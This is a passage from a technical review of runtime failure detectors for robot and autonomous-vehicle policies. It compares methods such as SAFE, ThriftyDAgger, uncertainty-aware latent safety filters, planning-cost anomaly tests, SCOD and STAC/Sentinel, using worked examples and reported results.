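For the simulated test, Rajaprakash and colleagues used LIBERO-Plus, a benchmark with stronger changes than those in the training scenes. The shift cut π0's success rate from about 96% in the original runs to 64% in the 2,406 test runs, and OpenVLA's from 82% to 29%. The real-world tests used a robot arm in a laboratory and introduced clutter, new objects, different lighting and changed starting positions.

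The table gives F1 scores, which combine the fraction of alarms that are right with the fraction of failures that trigger an alarm. A perfect detector scores 1. Each score is an average over alarm thresholds set to permit false alarm rates from 10% to 90%.

| Policy and setting | *SAFE* | *SAFECAST* | Alarm on every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0, simulation | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| OpenVLA, simulation | 0.86 | 0.87 | 0.83 |
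| π0, real arm | 0.41 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| π0-FAST, real arm | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.77 |

The disturbed scenes helped in all four cases, but the last column makes the results less impressive. For π0 on the real arm, an alarm on every run scores far better than either detector. This is partly a flaw of the F1 score, which gives no credit for staying silent during a success, so it favours constant alarms when failures are common. Still, with so many failures to find, a low F1 score means the detector missed a large share of them. Averages over permitted false alarm rates as high as 90% are also a poor guide to practical use. At a permitted rate of 10%, the improvement in simulation was larger, from 0.81 to 0.90 for π0 and from 0.88 to 0.94 for OpenVLA.

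Training on more kinds of disturbance did not generally improve detection. Rajaprakash and colleagues found that detectors trained on changes in lighting, table texture and grammar mostly did worse than those trained on added objects and simple rewording. They also report that combining visual and language changes works best. The F1 scores support this, but for π0, a separate measure of how well the detector's scores distinguish failures from successes was lower with the combination (0.28) than with visual changes alone (0.47).

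Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge that the method does not restore the conformal guarantee. Detection may still get worse under disturbances unlike those in training, so an engineer has to guess in advance what will go wrong. For example, a robot trained with extra objects on the table may be no better prepared for a worn gripper.

One result suggests that many of the failures used for training can come from a simulator. Rajaprakash and colleagues trained a failure detector for π0 entirely on simulated runs and set its threshold with disturbed runs on the real arm. It had an F1 score of 0.52 on real test runs, compared with 0.48 for a detector trained and calibrated only on the smaller set of real runs.

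## Scores based on predicted value and planning cost

A failure predictor learns from one label per run, and its training runs must include failures like those it will meet. A detector can instead use a value function V(s), which estimates the policy's return, or its chance of success, from state s onwards. Many robots already have one, because reinforcement learning often trains one along with the policy. The value function predicts the outcome at every step, so the detector can respond as soon as the prediction gets worse.

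### Surprises that change the value

Let rₜ be the reward at step t and γ the discount factor, a number from 0 to 1 that gives later rewards less weight. The temporal-difference error is

δₜ = rₜ + γV(sₜ₊₁) − V(sₜ)

V(sₜ) is the forecast before the step, and the first two terms are the revised forecast after it. A negative error means the step went worse than expected. If V is accurate for the policy, the errors average zero in the training environments.

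Now multiply each error by γᵗ and add them up over a run of T steps. The error at step t contributes +γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁) and the next error contributes −γᵗ⁺¹V(sₜ₊₁), so these terms cancel, leaving

sum of γᵗδₜ = sum of γᵗrₜ + γᵀV(final state) − V(s₀)

The value of the final state is zero because the robot has no more reward to collect. The discounted sum of the errors is therefore the return the robot obtained minus the return predicted at the start. This equality follows from algebra, so it holds for any V, however inaccurate.

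A surprise therefore affects the score only as far as it changes the reward or the value. Suppose a delivery robot crossing a hall has a 0.9 chance of success, with a reward of 1 for success at the end and no discounting. If the floor has a new colour but the next state is still worth 0.9, the error is 0. If the floor is wet, the robot skids 20% of the time into a state worth 0.4. Each skid has an error of −0.5, so the mean error is −0.10. The failure rate doubles from 0.1 to 0.2, and the batch test would need about 150 runs to detect this from outcomes. A detector that uses the value could respond to the first skid, as long as such drops are rare in training.

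A detector based on raw prediction error may do the opposite and rank the colour change above the skid. Suppose it predicts the next camera image and computes the mean squared error. If the new colour changes 40% of the pixels by 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1, the error is 0.036. If a skid changes 5% of the pixels by the same amount, the error is 0.0045, one eighth as large.

Temporal-difference errors also miss some drops in performance, because they measure only the harm that V did not predict. For example, if the robot can see from the doorway that a hall is crowded, V might start at 0.6. If the robot then succeeds 60% of the time, the errors average zero even though its performance has fallen. A detector should therefore also track the starting values. If V is right on average in training, the change in expected return equals the change in the average starting value plus the average sum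 of errors at deployment.

The more serious problem appears halfway through a run. With no discounting and a reward only at the end, the errors up to step k add up to V(sₖ) − V(s₀), because the intermediate values cancel. The warning therefore depends on the accuracy of V at the robot's current state, and V is least reliable in unfamiliar states. The new floor colour scored 0 because its value was assumed to be right. But a learned V also takes the camera image as input, and if it has never processed a red floor, it may return 0.6, which is a false alarm. It may also return 0.9 for a skid unlike anything in its training runs, in which case there is no warning until the crash. The final reward corrects both mistakes, but by then the operator already knows the outcome.

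### Ensembles of value functions

One remedy is to train several value functions, each from a different random start or on a different resample of the runs, and distrust V where they disagree. Suppose five networks estimate the robot's chance of success on the red floor at 0.9, 0.9, 0.85, 0.5 and 0.35. Their average is 0.7, but a more cautious rule would use the lowest estimate and raise an alarm.

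This brings back some alarms on harmless novelty, but fewer than a pure novelty score would raise, because a new colour that all five networks ignore does not make them disagree. Agreement is weak evidence of safety because the networks learn from the same runs. If none of those runs includes a wet floor, all five may return 0.9 for a skid.

### Asking a person when the state is risky or unfamiliar

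Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, rely on a learned value only in familiar states. Their robot learns by imitation and can ask a person to take over. A critic, which is a value function that also takes the proposed action as input, estimates the discounted probability Q(s, a) of reaching the goal. The risk is then

risk(s, a) = 1 − Q(s, a)

Hoque and colleagues train the critic by minimizing its squared temporal-difference error on recorded steps. Training requires a record of when the robot reached its goal, but no separate failure labels. Because of discounting, the risk depends on the time to the goal as well as on danger. With γ at 0.99, a robot certain to reach its goal in 100 steps has a risk of 0.63.

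The robot asks for help if the risk exceeds one threshold or the novelty exceeds another. It measures novelty as the variance among the actions of several copies of the policy. High novelty alone triggers a handover because the critic is unreliable far from its training states. The supervisor chooses how often the robot may ask, here at 1% of time steps, and each threshold is the level that 1% of the robot's earlier states exceeded. The robot therefore treats the riskiest 1% of familiar states as risky even if the policy almost never fails.

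In the main experiment, a simulated arm picked up a ring and placed it over a cylinder.

| Reasons for a handover | Success of the trained policy alone | Success with handovers |
|---|---|---|
| Novelty or risk | 73 of 100 | 20 of 20 |
| Risk only | 49 of 100 | 12 of 20 |
| Novelty only | 49 of 100 | 18 of 20 |

The middle column measures how useful the handovers were for training, while the last column comes closer to measuring how well they detected failures. The two policies trained with a single criterion performed equally well on their own, but handovers based on risk alone raised success only to 12 in 20, which is hard to distinguish from success without help. One reason is that the critic rarely triggered a handover, with 0.33 per successful run against 1.39 for novelty alone. The critic is still useful at familiar but difficult moments, such as when the ring wedges against the side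 of the cylinder, which a novelty score can easily miss.

This remedy brings back alarms on harmless novelty by design. Novelty triggered handovers at 1.15% of time steps and risk at 0.79%, so novelty caused about 60% of handovers. Hoque and colleagues do not report how many of the novelty handovers happened in states where the robot would have succeeded alone. An unnecessary handover is a fairly minor problem here, because it takes some of a person's attention but also produces a new demonstration for training. The same rule would be a much bigger problem for a drone that must land at every alarm.

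### Treating uncertain predictions as failures

A robot can also use predictions to avoid danger before it gets there. A world model is a network that compresses camera images into a short list of numbers, the latent state z, and predicts how an action will change it. A latent safety filter uses these predictions to compute a safety value:

V(z) = min( ℓ(z), maximum over actions of V(z′) )

Here ℓ(z) comes from a classifier and is negative for states it labels as failures. z′ is the state the world model predicts after the action. Unlike an expected return, V describes the worst moment along the best path still available. If V is below zero, no action can prevent a failure. The filter checks each action the policy proposes and substitutes a safer one if the resulting value would be too low.

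Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) give an example of how this goes wrong in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained a world model for a simulated car on data in which the car never entered one of two forbidden regions. When they used the model to simulate the car driving into that region, it predicted that the car would instantly jump to a safe place outside. A filter based on that model would rate driving into the region as safe.

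Their remedy is to count an uncertain prediction as a failure. In the robot-arm experiments, five small networks predict the next latent state, and u measures how much they disagree beyond the random variation that each network expects. The classifier's output ℓ(z) becomes

min( ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) )

where κ is a positive constant. This is negative whenever u exceeds the threshold ε, so the filter steers away from actions with unpredictable consequences. Seo and colleagues set ε with a conformal quantile over recorded trajectories held out from training, so the limit on false alarms does not cover harmless novelty.

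In simulation, a robot arm had to pull the middle block from a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table covers 1,000 random starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Ran out of time | Actions overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| Known failures only | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7.2% |
| Known failures and uncertainty | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 37.7% |

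Making the filter account for uncertainty reduced failures by a third, but the filter then overrode five times as many actions, and most of the avoided failures became runs that timed out. With a second policy, trained by imitation, the filter for known failures raised the failure rate from 0.44 to 0.51. The uncertainty-aware filter lowered it to 0.15, but 28% of runs timed out.

Seo and colleagues used a real robot arm playing Jenga to replay 50 recorded action sequences that had made the tower collapse. The tower collapsed in 82% of the replays with the ordinary filter and in 8% with the uncertainty-aware one. This is strong evidence that the uncertainty-aware filter prevents failures, but the test doesn't measure how often it interferes with good sequences, because every sequence replayed had caused a collapse.

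The evidence on harmless novelty is mixed. When the target block changed colour, the uncertainty stayed below the threshold and the robot carried on. Larger visual changes pushed the uncertainty above the threshold even for the fallback action, and the robot halted. The outcome depends on how well the world model handles the change, so a policy that works well under a new lamp would still be stopped if the world model handled the new images poorly.

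In one of the simulated car experiments, the car had to avoid an obstacle in the centre of a square. Driving out of the square was safe but unfamiliar, and penalising it would have made the filter too cautious. Seo and colleagues therefore used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty outside the square. This requires advance information about which unfamiliar places are safe, which a robot in a new building doesn't have.

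The same task shows when the penalty helps. When the data consisted only of 1,000 expert drives that never got into danger, the ordinary filter had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on safe and on unsafe states) of 0.50, which is chance level. The uncertainty-aware filter reached 0.84, so it recognised many dangerous states even though the data contained no failures. Once the data included 500 random drives, some of them unsafe, both filters reached 0.97. Treating unfamiliar states as unsafe worked well without failure data because the expert drives covered most of the safe region and the researchers had exempted the safe area outside the square by hand.

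### Prediction errors that raise the planning cost

Unlike the robots above, autonomous cars often have an explicit cost function that the planner uses to compare possible paths. It may combine distance to other vehicles, time to collision, progress and comfort. Engineers write this function by hand instead of training it from data, so it does not become unreliable on an unfamiliar street, although its perception and forecast inputs can.

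In *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles*, Farid, Veer and colleagues (2022) use the planning cost to judge errors in the module that predicts how other road users will move. Suppose the module predicts that a nearby car will stay in its lane. If the car turns into the autonomous vehicle's path, the planning cost rises and the detector should raise an alarm. No alarm should follow if the car turns away instead, because the planning cost falls even though the prediction was just as wrong.

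At each planning cycle, the detector draws M random forecasts from the module and computes the planning cost of each at every future time step. It sorts the M costs for each step from low to high. When that step arrives, the detector recomputes the cost from the road users' actual positions and raises an alarm if this observed cost is at least as high as the one in position M − n. Farid and colleagues call an observed cost anomalous if it lies in the top fraction p of the distribution the module predicted. The planner already needs these costs, so the detector adds less than 0.1 milliseconds.

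M and n can be chosen without any data. Each sampled cost lies in the top fraction p with probability p, so the number of samples in that fraction, X, follows a binomial distribution. The false positive rate is at most P(X ≤ n), and the false negative rate is at most P(X > n). With p at 5% and 59 samples, raising an alarm only when the observed cost reaches the highest sample keeps the false positive rate below 5%. Keeping the false negative rate below 5% instead requires an alarm once the observed cost reaches the 53rd lowest sample.

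The two limits add up to 1, so they cannot both be small. Farid and colleagues attribute this to their analysis rather than to the detector. That is true for costs well away from the boundary, but at the boundary no detector can do better, because it would have to respond differently to two nearly equal costs.

These limits concern sampling error and provide little information about harm. Even with a perfect forecasting module, the observed cost would fall in the top 5% of predicted costs 5% of the time. An observed cost can also exceed every prediction and still be low, as when a car expected to stay 40 metres away comes within 35 metres. Conversely, a danger triggers no alarm if the module forecast it correctly, just as a low starting value produces no temporal-difference errors.

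Farid and colleagues tested the detector on 2,568 simulated forecasts they had labelled by eye, 3.5% of which were harmful errors. They also ran it on collision-free recordings of human drivers, where nearly every alarm is unnecessary. The table gives the AUROC for the first test and the share of forecasts that triggered an alarm in the second.

| Basis of the alarm | AUROC | Alarms on safe human driving |
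|---|---|---|
| Rank among predicted costs | 0.946 | 5.4% or 6.4%, depending on calibration |
| Greenberg and Mannor's partial test | 0.932 | 5.8% |
| Greenberg and Mannor's uniform test | 0.912 | 5.4% |
| Time to collision | 0.864 | 17.4% |
| Worst-case behaviour of other cars | 0.862 | 8.8% |
| Low predicted probability of the observed path | 0.693 | 58.5% |

The last row is an ordinary surprise score, which measures how badly the forecast fitted what happened. It raised alarms on more than half of the safe driving. Passing the errors through the cost function removes most of these alarms, and the choice of statistical test on the costs matters much less.

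The version calibrated to miss fewer than 5% of anomalies missed 13.9% of the errors that people had labelled as harmful. Farid and colleagues explain that the top 5% of predicted costs does not match what people would call harmful errors. The best threshold in hindsight was roughly the top 35%, at which the detector missed 7.9% of harmful errors and raised false alarms on 8.4% of the other forecasts. Because harmful errors were rare, only about 28% of its alarms were right. This base-rate problem would be worse on real roads if harmful errors are rarer there.

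A high cost does not prove that the forecast was to blame, because the car may have had no better option. Nakamura, Tian and Bajcsy (2024), in *Not All Errors Are Made Equal*, deal with this by using regret, which compares what the robot did with the best it could have done in hindsight. They convert rewards into probabilities so that scores from different situations are comparable:

regret = (probability of the best plan) − (probability of the executed plan)

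Both probabilities come from the robot's planner, given what the other road users actually did. In one simulated scene, the car expects a stopped truck to move off, changes lane and collides. In another, it swerves harder than necessary at an intersection. The plain difference in reward is almost the same for the two scenes, at 11.4 and 11.7, but the regret is 0.56 for the collision and 0.34 for the swerve.

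Regret requires a record of how everyone behaved, so it can't warn a robot during a run. Nakamura and colleagues use it afterwards to choose training data. Retraining the forecasting module on the 23% of deployment data with high regret worked about as well as retraining it on all of that data.

### Perception errors that put the plan at risk

The observed cost in these detectors depends on what the car perceives. If its cameras miss a crossing vehicle, the cost doesn't include that vehicle, so it can't trigger an alarm. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) therefore compares the perceived scene with alternatives that might be true.

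In their design, a fault detector first flags an inconsistency, such as an obstacle that appears on the radar but not on the camera. A scene generator then produces plausible scenes that contain the obstacle. Finally, a risk estimator keeps the car's current plan fixed, draws 1,000 possible futures from the perceived scene and 1,000 from the plausible ones, and computes a cost for each.

Let A be the cost in the perceived scene and B the cost in a plausible one. The threshold θ is the level that A stays at or below with probability p. The relative scenario risk is

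P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

which is the chance that the plausible scene is dangerous when the perceived one looks normal. A correctly perceived car that cuts in raises both costs, so it does not trigger an alarm merely because the system has also misjudged the speed of a distant cyclist.

The two sets of futures come from separate simulations, so nobody knows how A and B vary together. Antonante and colleagues get round this with copulas, functions that describe how random quantities depend on each other. Write v for the probability that B is at most θ. Whatever the dependence, the probability that both costs are at most θ can't exceed p or v, so

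relative risk ≥ 1 − min(p, v)/p

The detector raises an alarm if this lower limit exceeds 0.9. With p at 0.95, this requires v to be below 0.095, so more than 90% of the plausible futures must have a higher planning cost than nearly all the futures the car expected. The algorithm also allows for sampling error, with a margin of 0.039 on each estimated probability for 1,000 samples at 90% confidence.

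A test of the estimator used 100 simulated driving scenarios with errors inserted by hand, such as missed obstacles, phantom obstacles and wrong speeds. The error led to a collision in 24 of them. With p at 0.99, the estimator detected 22 of the 24 and raised five false alarms, for an F1 score of 0.86. The first alarm came an average of 4.7 seconds before the collision (median 3.0 seconds).

The best of the alternative methods scored 0.43, about half the new estimator's score and barely above the 0.39 that an alarm in every scenario would have scored. The number of false alarms is a more informative comparison. One alternative, which assumes that the other vehicles will try to collide, raised an alarm in about 71 of the 76 harmless scenarios, while the new estimator did so in five.

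The statistical guarantee does not cover the best result as it stands. To allow for sampling error, the formula sets θ at a sampled cost that a fraction p + 0.039 of the samples do not exceed. At p = 0.99 this fraction is above 1, so no such cost exists and the detector should never raise an alarm. The software may use the highest sampled cost instead, though Antonante and colleagues do not say so. Using that cost would be sound, because the probability that all 1,000 samples fall below the true 99% level is only about 0.00004. At p = 0.95, where the formula works, the F1 score was 0.79.

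A larger reservation is that the experiment tested only the third part of the design. Antonante and colleagues made the plausible scenes by adding a little noise to the true one (a standard deviation of 0.2 metres for positions), so the estimator had almost perfect information about what the car had missed. In traffic, the scene generator would have to infer this from the car's sensors just after one of them had failed.

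## Scores based on how the policy's actions respond

Action-response scores use the policy's own output instead of a value function's predictions, so they need no costs, recorded failures or predicted outcomes.

If a drone's policy chooses the same manoeuvres in a repainted room as it did before, the change is harmless, because paint doesn't affect how a drone flies. If the new colour makes the policy choose different manoeuvres, or split its probability among several, the change may matter.

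A deployed robot has no image of the same scene with the old paint, so it can't run the obvious test of comparing the policy's action with the one the policy would have taken before the repainting. Each score instead uses something the robot can compute.

### Entropy and ensemble disagreement

The cheapest score is the entropy of the policy's probabilities over its possible actions:

H(s) = − sum over actions of π(a | s) ln π(a | s)

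If the policy gives one manoeuvre a probability of 0.97 and three others 0.01 each, the entropy is about 0.17. If it splits its probability equally between two manoeuvres, the entropy is 0.69. The policy already computes these probabilities, so the score takes almost no extra computation.

Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues (2020) reasoned in *Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* that training should lower a policy's entropy in the states it visits and leave entropy higher elsewhere. They tested this on CoinRun, a video game where a character must reach a coin while avoiding pits and enemies. They trained each policy on four levels and kept the eight policies that reached the maximum score. Then they measured how well entropy separated states in the training levels from states in new ones.

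Entropy did fall during training, but the final policies gave a median AUROC of only 0.63, compared with 0.74 for the same policies after their first training update, when they could barely play. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network first learns general features of the images and later keeps mainly those it needs to play well. If so, the early policy's entropy is useful because it reflects novelty rather than the task.

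The experiment cannot show whether entropy detects harm, because the labels record only whether a level was new. If a policy played a new level perfectly and confidently, that level would count as a missed detection. Sedlmeier and colleagues leave open how the score behaves when a policy generalises to new states.

Entropy also misses confident mistakes. An ensemble can catch some of these, because its networks may each be confident about a different action. Suppose five networks propose steering angles of 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10 degrees in a familiar corridor, but 10, 12, −15, −14 and 11 degrees in a new one. The variance is much larger in the new corridor, and Hoque and colleagues' robot used high variance as its sign of novelty.

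An ensemble of five steering networks can disagree even when the policy would succeed. The networks may choose different angles because the robot could pass a pillar on either side. The deployed network may also steer correctly while the other four don't, which causes a false alarm. The ensemble also requires five times as much training and five evaluations for every action.

### Weight changes that the training data permit

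Sharma, Azizan and Pavone (2021), in *Sketching Curvature for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection for Deep Neural Networks*, get a similar measure from one trained network. Their method, SCOD, considers changes to the network's weights that would leave its outputs on the training data almost the same, and estimates how far those changes could move the output on a new input.

For a network with one output, let g be the gradient at the new input, which lists how much the output changes per unit change in each weight. With M training inputs and outputs of unit variance, the score is

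ε² × ( |g|² − sum over j of [λⱼ / (λⱼ + 1/(2Mε²))] (uⱼ · g)² )

Each uⱼ is a direction in which changing the weights affects the training outputs, and λⱼ measures how strongly. The constant ε sets how far the weights may vary where the data don't constrain them. The fraction is close to 1 for directions with a strong effect, so the score is roughly ε² times the squared length of what remains of g after removing its components along those directions.

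Take a policy that steers by the rule

w₁ × (distance to the wall) + w₂ × (redness of the wall)

If every training wall is white (redness 0), the data determine w₁ but not w₂. For a wall with redness 1, the w₂ component of g is 1, so with ε = 1 the score is about 1, even if the trained w₂ is 0 and the colour has no effect on the steering. SCOD therefore responds when the action could have changed, even if it did not. If the training walls had come in many colours that were irrelevant to the steering, the data would have fixed w₂ near 0 and the score would be close to 0.

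The full matrix of weight effects is too large to store. For TaxiNet, a network with 11 million weights, it would have more than 10¹⁴ entries. SCOD compresses the matrix with random projections during a single pass over the training data and keeps only the strongest directions. This approximation makes the score too high rather than too low. The pass took less than 30 minutes for TaxiNet's 30,000 training images.

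At deployment, SCOD needs one backward pass through the network for each output, so the amount of computation depends on the number of outputs. The table gives times in milliseconds per input.

| | TaxiNet, 2 outputs | Digit classifier, 5 outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 2.1 | 0.4 |
| SCOD | 18.1 | 6.1 |
| SCOD on the last layers only | 7.3 | 4.3 |
| Ensemble of five | 30.8 | 3.2 |

TaxiNet estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway from a wing-mounted camera. Sharma and colleagues mostly tested whether SCOD could recognise images from a different source, such as cloudy evenings for a network trained on clear mornings. In a test closer to task-driven detection, they mixed morning and afternoon images from clear days and labelled each by the size of the network's error. SCOD separated large errors from small ones about as well as the ensemble did, and better than the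 other methods that work on an already trained network. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one network and one mild change in the shadows. An error in estimated position also doesn't necessarily harm the task, because the aircraft might still taxi safely.

### The likelihood of an input and output together

Another approach is to ask whether the output is normal for the input. Raonić, Mishra and Lanthaler (2025), in *Towards a Certificate of Trust*, train a second network, a diffusion model, on pairs of inputs x and correct outputs y. At deployment they take the original model's prediction ŷ and compute the likelihood of the pair:

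ln p(x, ŷ) = ln p(x) + ln p(ŷ | x)

ln p(x) is low when the input x is unusual, as in an ordinary novelty score, and ln p(ŷ | x) is low when correct outputs for such inputs rarely look like ŷ.

They tested the score on scientific problems, including fluid flow, humidity forecasts and the outlining of brain tumours, to see whether low likelihood identified predictions with large errors. The AUROC averaged 0.945 over five datasets, ranging from 0.808 on the brain scans to 0.999 on one set of flows. The likelihood of the input alone did much worse. On a mixture of flow problems, it had no clear relation to the error, and the flows with the highest input likelihood still had large errors. Other scores computed from the same input-output pairs averaged between 0.906 and 0.927, so including the output seems to matter more than the choice of score.

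For a robot, ŷ would be the policy's action, and the training pairs could come from human demonstrations. The score could then catch a policy that drives straight at an obstacle where the demonstrators always turned. It would still flag some harmless changes, because a new wall colour lowers ln p(x) whatever the policy does. It also requires a second generative model, and each evaluation takes a fraction of a second, which may be too slow for a robot that chooses actions many times a second.

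### When several actions are valid

Many recent robot policies are trained on demonstrations that solve the same task in different ways. If half the demonstrators pass an obstacle on the left and half on the right, the policy should produce both kinds of path, because the average of the paths would go straight into the obstacle. A diffusion policy does this by starting from random numbers and refining them step by step into a sequence of actions, so different random numbers can give a different path.

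With such a policy, a wide spread of actions is normal and is only a weak sign of danger. Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking Failure Modes of Generative Policies*, therefore look at how the spread changes over time. A policy may plan to go left or right, but it shouldn't keep switching between them. The researchers considered ensembles too computationally demanding, since several diffusion policies would have to run at every step. SCOD would also need a lot of computation here, because a 16-step plan for two arms with 14 action dimensions in total contains 224 numbers.

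Their monitor, Sentinel, includes a temporal-consistency score called STAC. The policy plans 16 steps ahead, carries out the first four or eight, and then plans again. Successive plans therefore overlap by 12 or 8 steps. At each planning step STAC draws a batch of plans, 32 or 256 depending on the task, and compares the new batch with the previous one over the steps they share. One of its measures of distance is the maximum mean discrepancy:

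D = average k(a, a′) + average k(b, b′) − 2 × average k(a, b)

Here a and a′ are plans from the old batch, b and b′ are plans from the new one, and k measures the similarity between two plans, from 1 for identical plans to 0 for very different ones.

Suppose all the left-hand paths are nearly identical, and so are all the right-hand ones. If both batches are half left and half right, D is 0.5 + 0.5 − 1 = 0, despite the wide spread within each batch. If the old batch is evenly split and the new one goes entirely left, D is 0.5, although committing to one side is ordinary behavior. If the old batch goes entirely left and the new one entirely right, D is 2.

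STAC adds up these distances during the run and raises an alarm when the total exceeds a threshold set from successful runs. Agia and colleagues report that drawing the extra plans in parallel on a GPU adds little delay.

In the Close Box experiment, two simulated mobile arms had to fold down the three lids of a box. The policy succeeded in 91% of runs with boxes like those in training and in 41% with boxes of unfamiliar sizes. The table covers the unfamiliar boxes.

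| Score | Failures detected | Successes without an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| STAC | 99% | 93% |
| Policy's training loss on its own actions | 100% | 94% |
| Variance of the sampled actions | 28% | 100% |
| Distance from the old plan to the nearest new one | 100% | 27% |
| Novelty of the policy's internal features | 100% | 0% |

The ordinary novelty score in the bottom row raised an alarm on every success with an unfamiliar box, while STAC raised an alarm on almost none of them. STAC detected 99% of failures and raised no alarm in 94% of successes across familiar and unfamiliar boxes combined.

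Failed runs may last longer than successful ones, as in the simulator used for *SAFE*, and this gives an advantage to any detector that uses a running total. This difference in length alone can't explain STAC's results, because the detector based on variance also used a running total and missed most failures.

The policy's training loss did as well as STAC on this task, perhaps because the arms had fewer valid ways to close the box. In another simulation, where the robot could push a T-shaped block into place in many ways, only STAC exceeded 90% balanced accuracy.

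On a real robot that pushed a chair under a table, STAC detected eight of ten failures and raised one false alarm in ten successes. Action variance detected six failures and also raised one false alarm, but a difference of two runs is too small to rank the methods.

*Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes Sentinel, describes its monitors as detecting "impending failures". The 2024 study makes the weaker claim that the method detects failures as they occur. On the unfamiliar boxes, STAC raised an alarm after an average of 14.7 seconds in runs limited to 24 seconds.

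### Unchanged actions that fail and changed actions that work

An unchanged action can be wrong if the surroundings change its effect. Suppose a delivery robot moving at 2 metres per second always brakes half a metre from a wall. On a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, it stops after 0.34 metres. If water that the camera can't detect lowers the coefficient to 0.2, it needs 1.02 metres and hits the wall. The image and the braking command are the same in both cases, so entropy, ensemble disagreement, SCOD and joint likelihood are the same too. They would also be unchanged by the wind in Farid and colleagues' drone experiment.

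STAC might detect hidden changes like these because it keeps comparing plans during the run. Agia and colleagues explain that a plan stays consistent only while events develop roughly as they did in training. If the robot skids and later images don't match the plan, the next plan may change abruptly. But this works only if the policy replans in time and responds to the skid.

Policies can also fail when their plans are consistent. In a simulated task where two arms had to cover an object with a cloth, Agia and colleagues moved the object beyond its training positions. The success rate fell from 98% to 3%, typically because the arms released the cloth too early. The plans were smooth, and STAC detected only 12% of the failures across the original and new positions. It detected 44% across all their tests of this kind of failure.

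The consistency of the plans doesn't reveal whether the robot is making progress on the task, so Sentinel also includes a vision-language model that judges this from a video of the run. With this addition, Sentinel detected 88% of the failures in the cloth task and raised false alarms in 11% of the successful runs. The video model takes longer to respond, and one model needed an average of 14 seconds.

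The opposite mistake is to raise an alarm when the policy is right to change its action. If someone leaves a chair in a corridor, the robot should steer around it, but a score that compared its path with the usual one would raise an alarm. Something similar happened on the unfamiliar boxes, where the distance to the nearest new plan triggered alarms in 73% of successes, compared with only 3% on familiar boxes. The plans evidently changed more from step to step on the unfamiliar boxes, even though the arms still closed them.

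STAC avoids most of these alarms because it compares two recent plans, both made with the unfamiliar box in view. A person stepping in front of the robot mid-run is a harder case, because a good policy must then change its plan suddenly. The box experiment doesn't test this, since the researchers set each box's size before the run began.

A short calculation separates the effect on behaviour from the effect on the outcome. Let a be the action the policy would have taken in the old conditions and a′ the one it takes in the new. Let c and c′ give the expected cost of an action in the old and new conditions. Then

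c′(a′) − c(a) = [c′(a) − c(a)] + [c′(a′) − c′(a)]

The left-hand bracket is the harm the new conditions would do if the action stayed the same. The right-hand bracket is the further effect of changing the action. The table gives invented values for four cases.

| Change | Does the action change? | Harm if it stayed the same | Effect of changing it | Total rise in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New paint, ignored | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
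| New paint, robot swerves into a wall | Yes | 0 | +0.9 | +0.9 |
| Wet floor | No | +0.9 | 0 | +0.9 |
| Chair in the way, robot steers round it | Yes | +0.9 | −0.9 | 0 |

An action-response score can show at most whether a′ differs from a. That is enough to rule out harm if the engineer knows that only the appearance of the surroundings has changed, because such a change leaves the left-hand bracket at zero. Otherwise, the detector also needs information about the actions' consequences, either from a model of them, such as a value function, or from recorded outcomes.

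The outcomes have to come from the same task and a similar kind of shift. Going by the reported rates, runs in which STAC raised no alarm failed less than 2% of the time with a box of unfamiliar size, but about 97% of the time on a cloth task with the object in an unfamiliar position.

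## Setting alarm thresholds from successful runs only

To use a score such as STAC to detect failures, an engineer has to choose the threshold that triggers an alarm. Ideally the threshold lies between the scores of successful runs and those of failed ones, but the engineer may have no failed runs. Policies trained by imitation learn from successful demonstrations, and a good policy rarely fails when it is run. Causing failures deliberately could damage the robot or whatever is near it.

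Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, add that failures are too varied to list in advance. When one of their policies failed to put a square nut on a peg, the nut slipped out of the gripper early or late, ended up tilted in one of several ways, or never left the table. They therefore use only successful runs, and raise an alarm when a new run stops resembling them.

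### How 50 successful runs set the threshold

Lee and Har (2026), in *Perturbation-Based Epistemic Uncertainty for Failure Detection in Vision-Language-Action Models*, use the simplest version, a constant threshold. They record 50 successful runs, keep the highest score from each and sort these 50 scores from low to high. For a false alarm limit of 5%, the conformal rule gives the position

k = ⌈51 × 0.95⌉ = ⌈48.45⌉ = 49

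so the second-highest score becomes the threshold. A new successful run that is exchangeable with the 50 exceeds it with a probability of 2/51, or 3.9%.

A constant threshold is crude if the score rises and falls during a normal run. Many scores go up when the gripper closes on an object, for example, and a threshold high enough to allow for this will miss smaller rises at quieter moments. Functional conformal prediction, a version of the rule for whole curves, gives a threshold that changes over time:

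1. Compute the score at every time step of every successful run, and divide the runs into two groups, A and B.
2. At each step t, average the scores in group A to get μ(t), and measure their spread s(t).
3. For each run in group B, find the largest deviation, which is the maximum over t of (score(t) − μ(t)) / s(t).
4. Sort these deviations and let h be the one at the conformal rank. The threshold at step t is μ(t) + h × s(t).

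(The appendix by Xu and colleagues prints the difference in step 3 the other way round. That would measure how far scores fall below the average, so it is presumably a slip.)

Suppose group B has 50 runs and the three largest deviations are 2.6, 3.0 and 4.2. The 49th smallest is 3.0, so h is 3.0. If the score averages 1 with a spread of 0.1 while the arm approaches the object, the threshold there is 1.3. If it averages 2 with a spread of 0.5 while the gripper closes, the threshold is 3.5. A score of 2.5 therefore triggers an alarm during the approach but not while the gripper closes. The 3.9% limit applies to the whole run, because each run contributes only its largest deviation.

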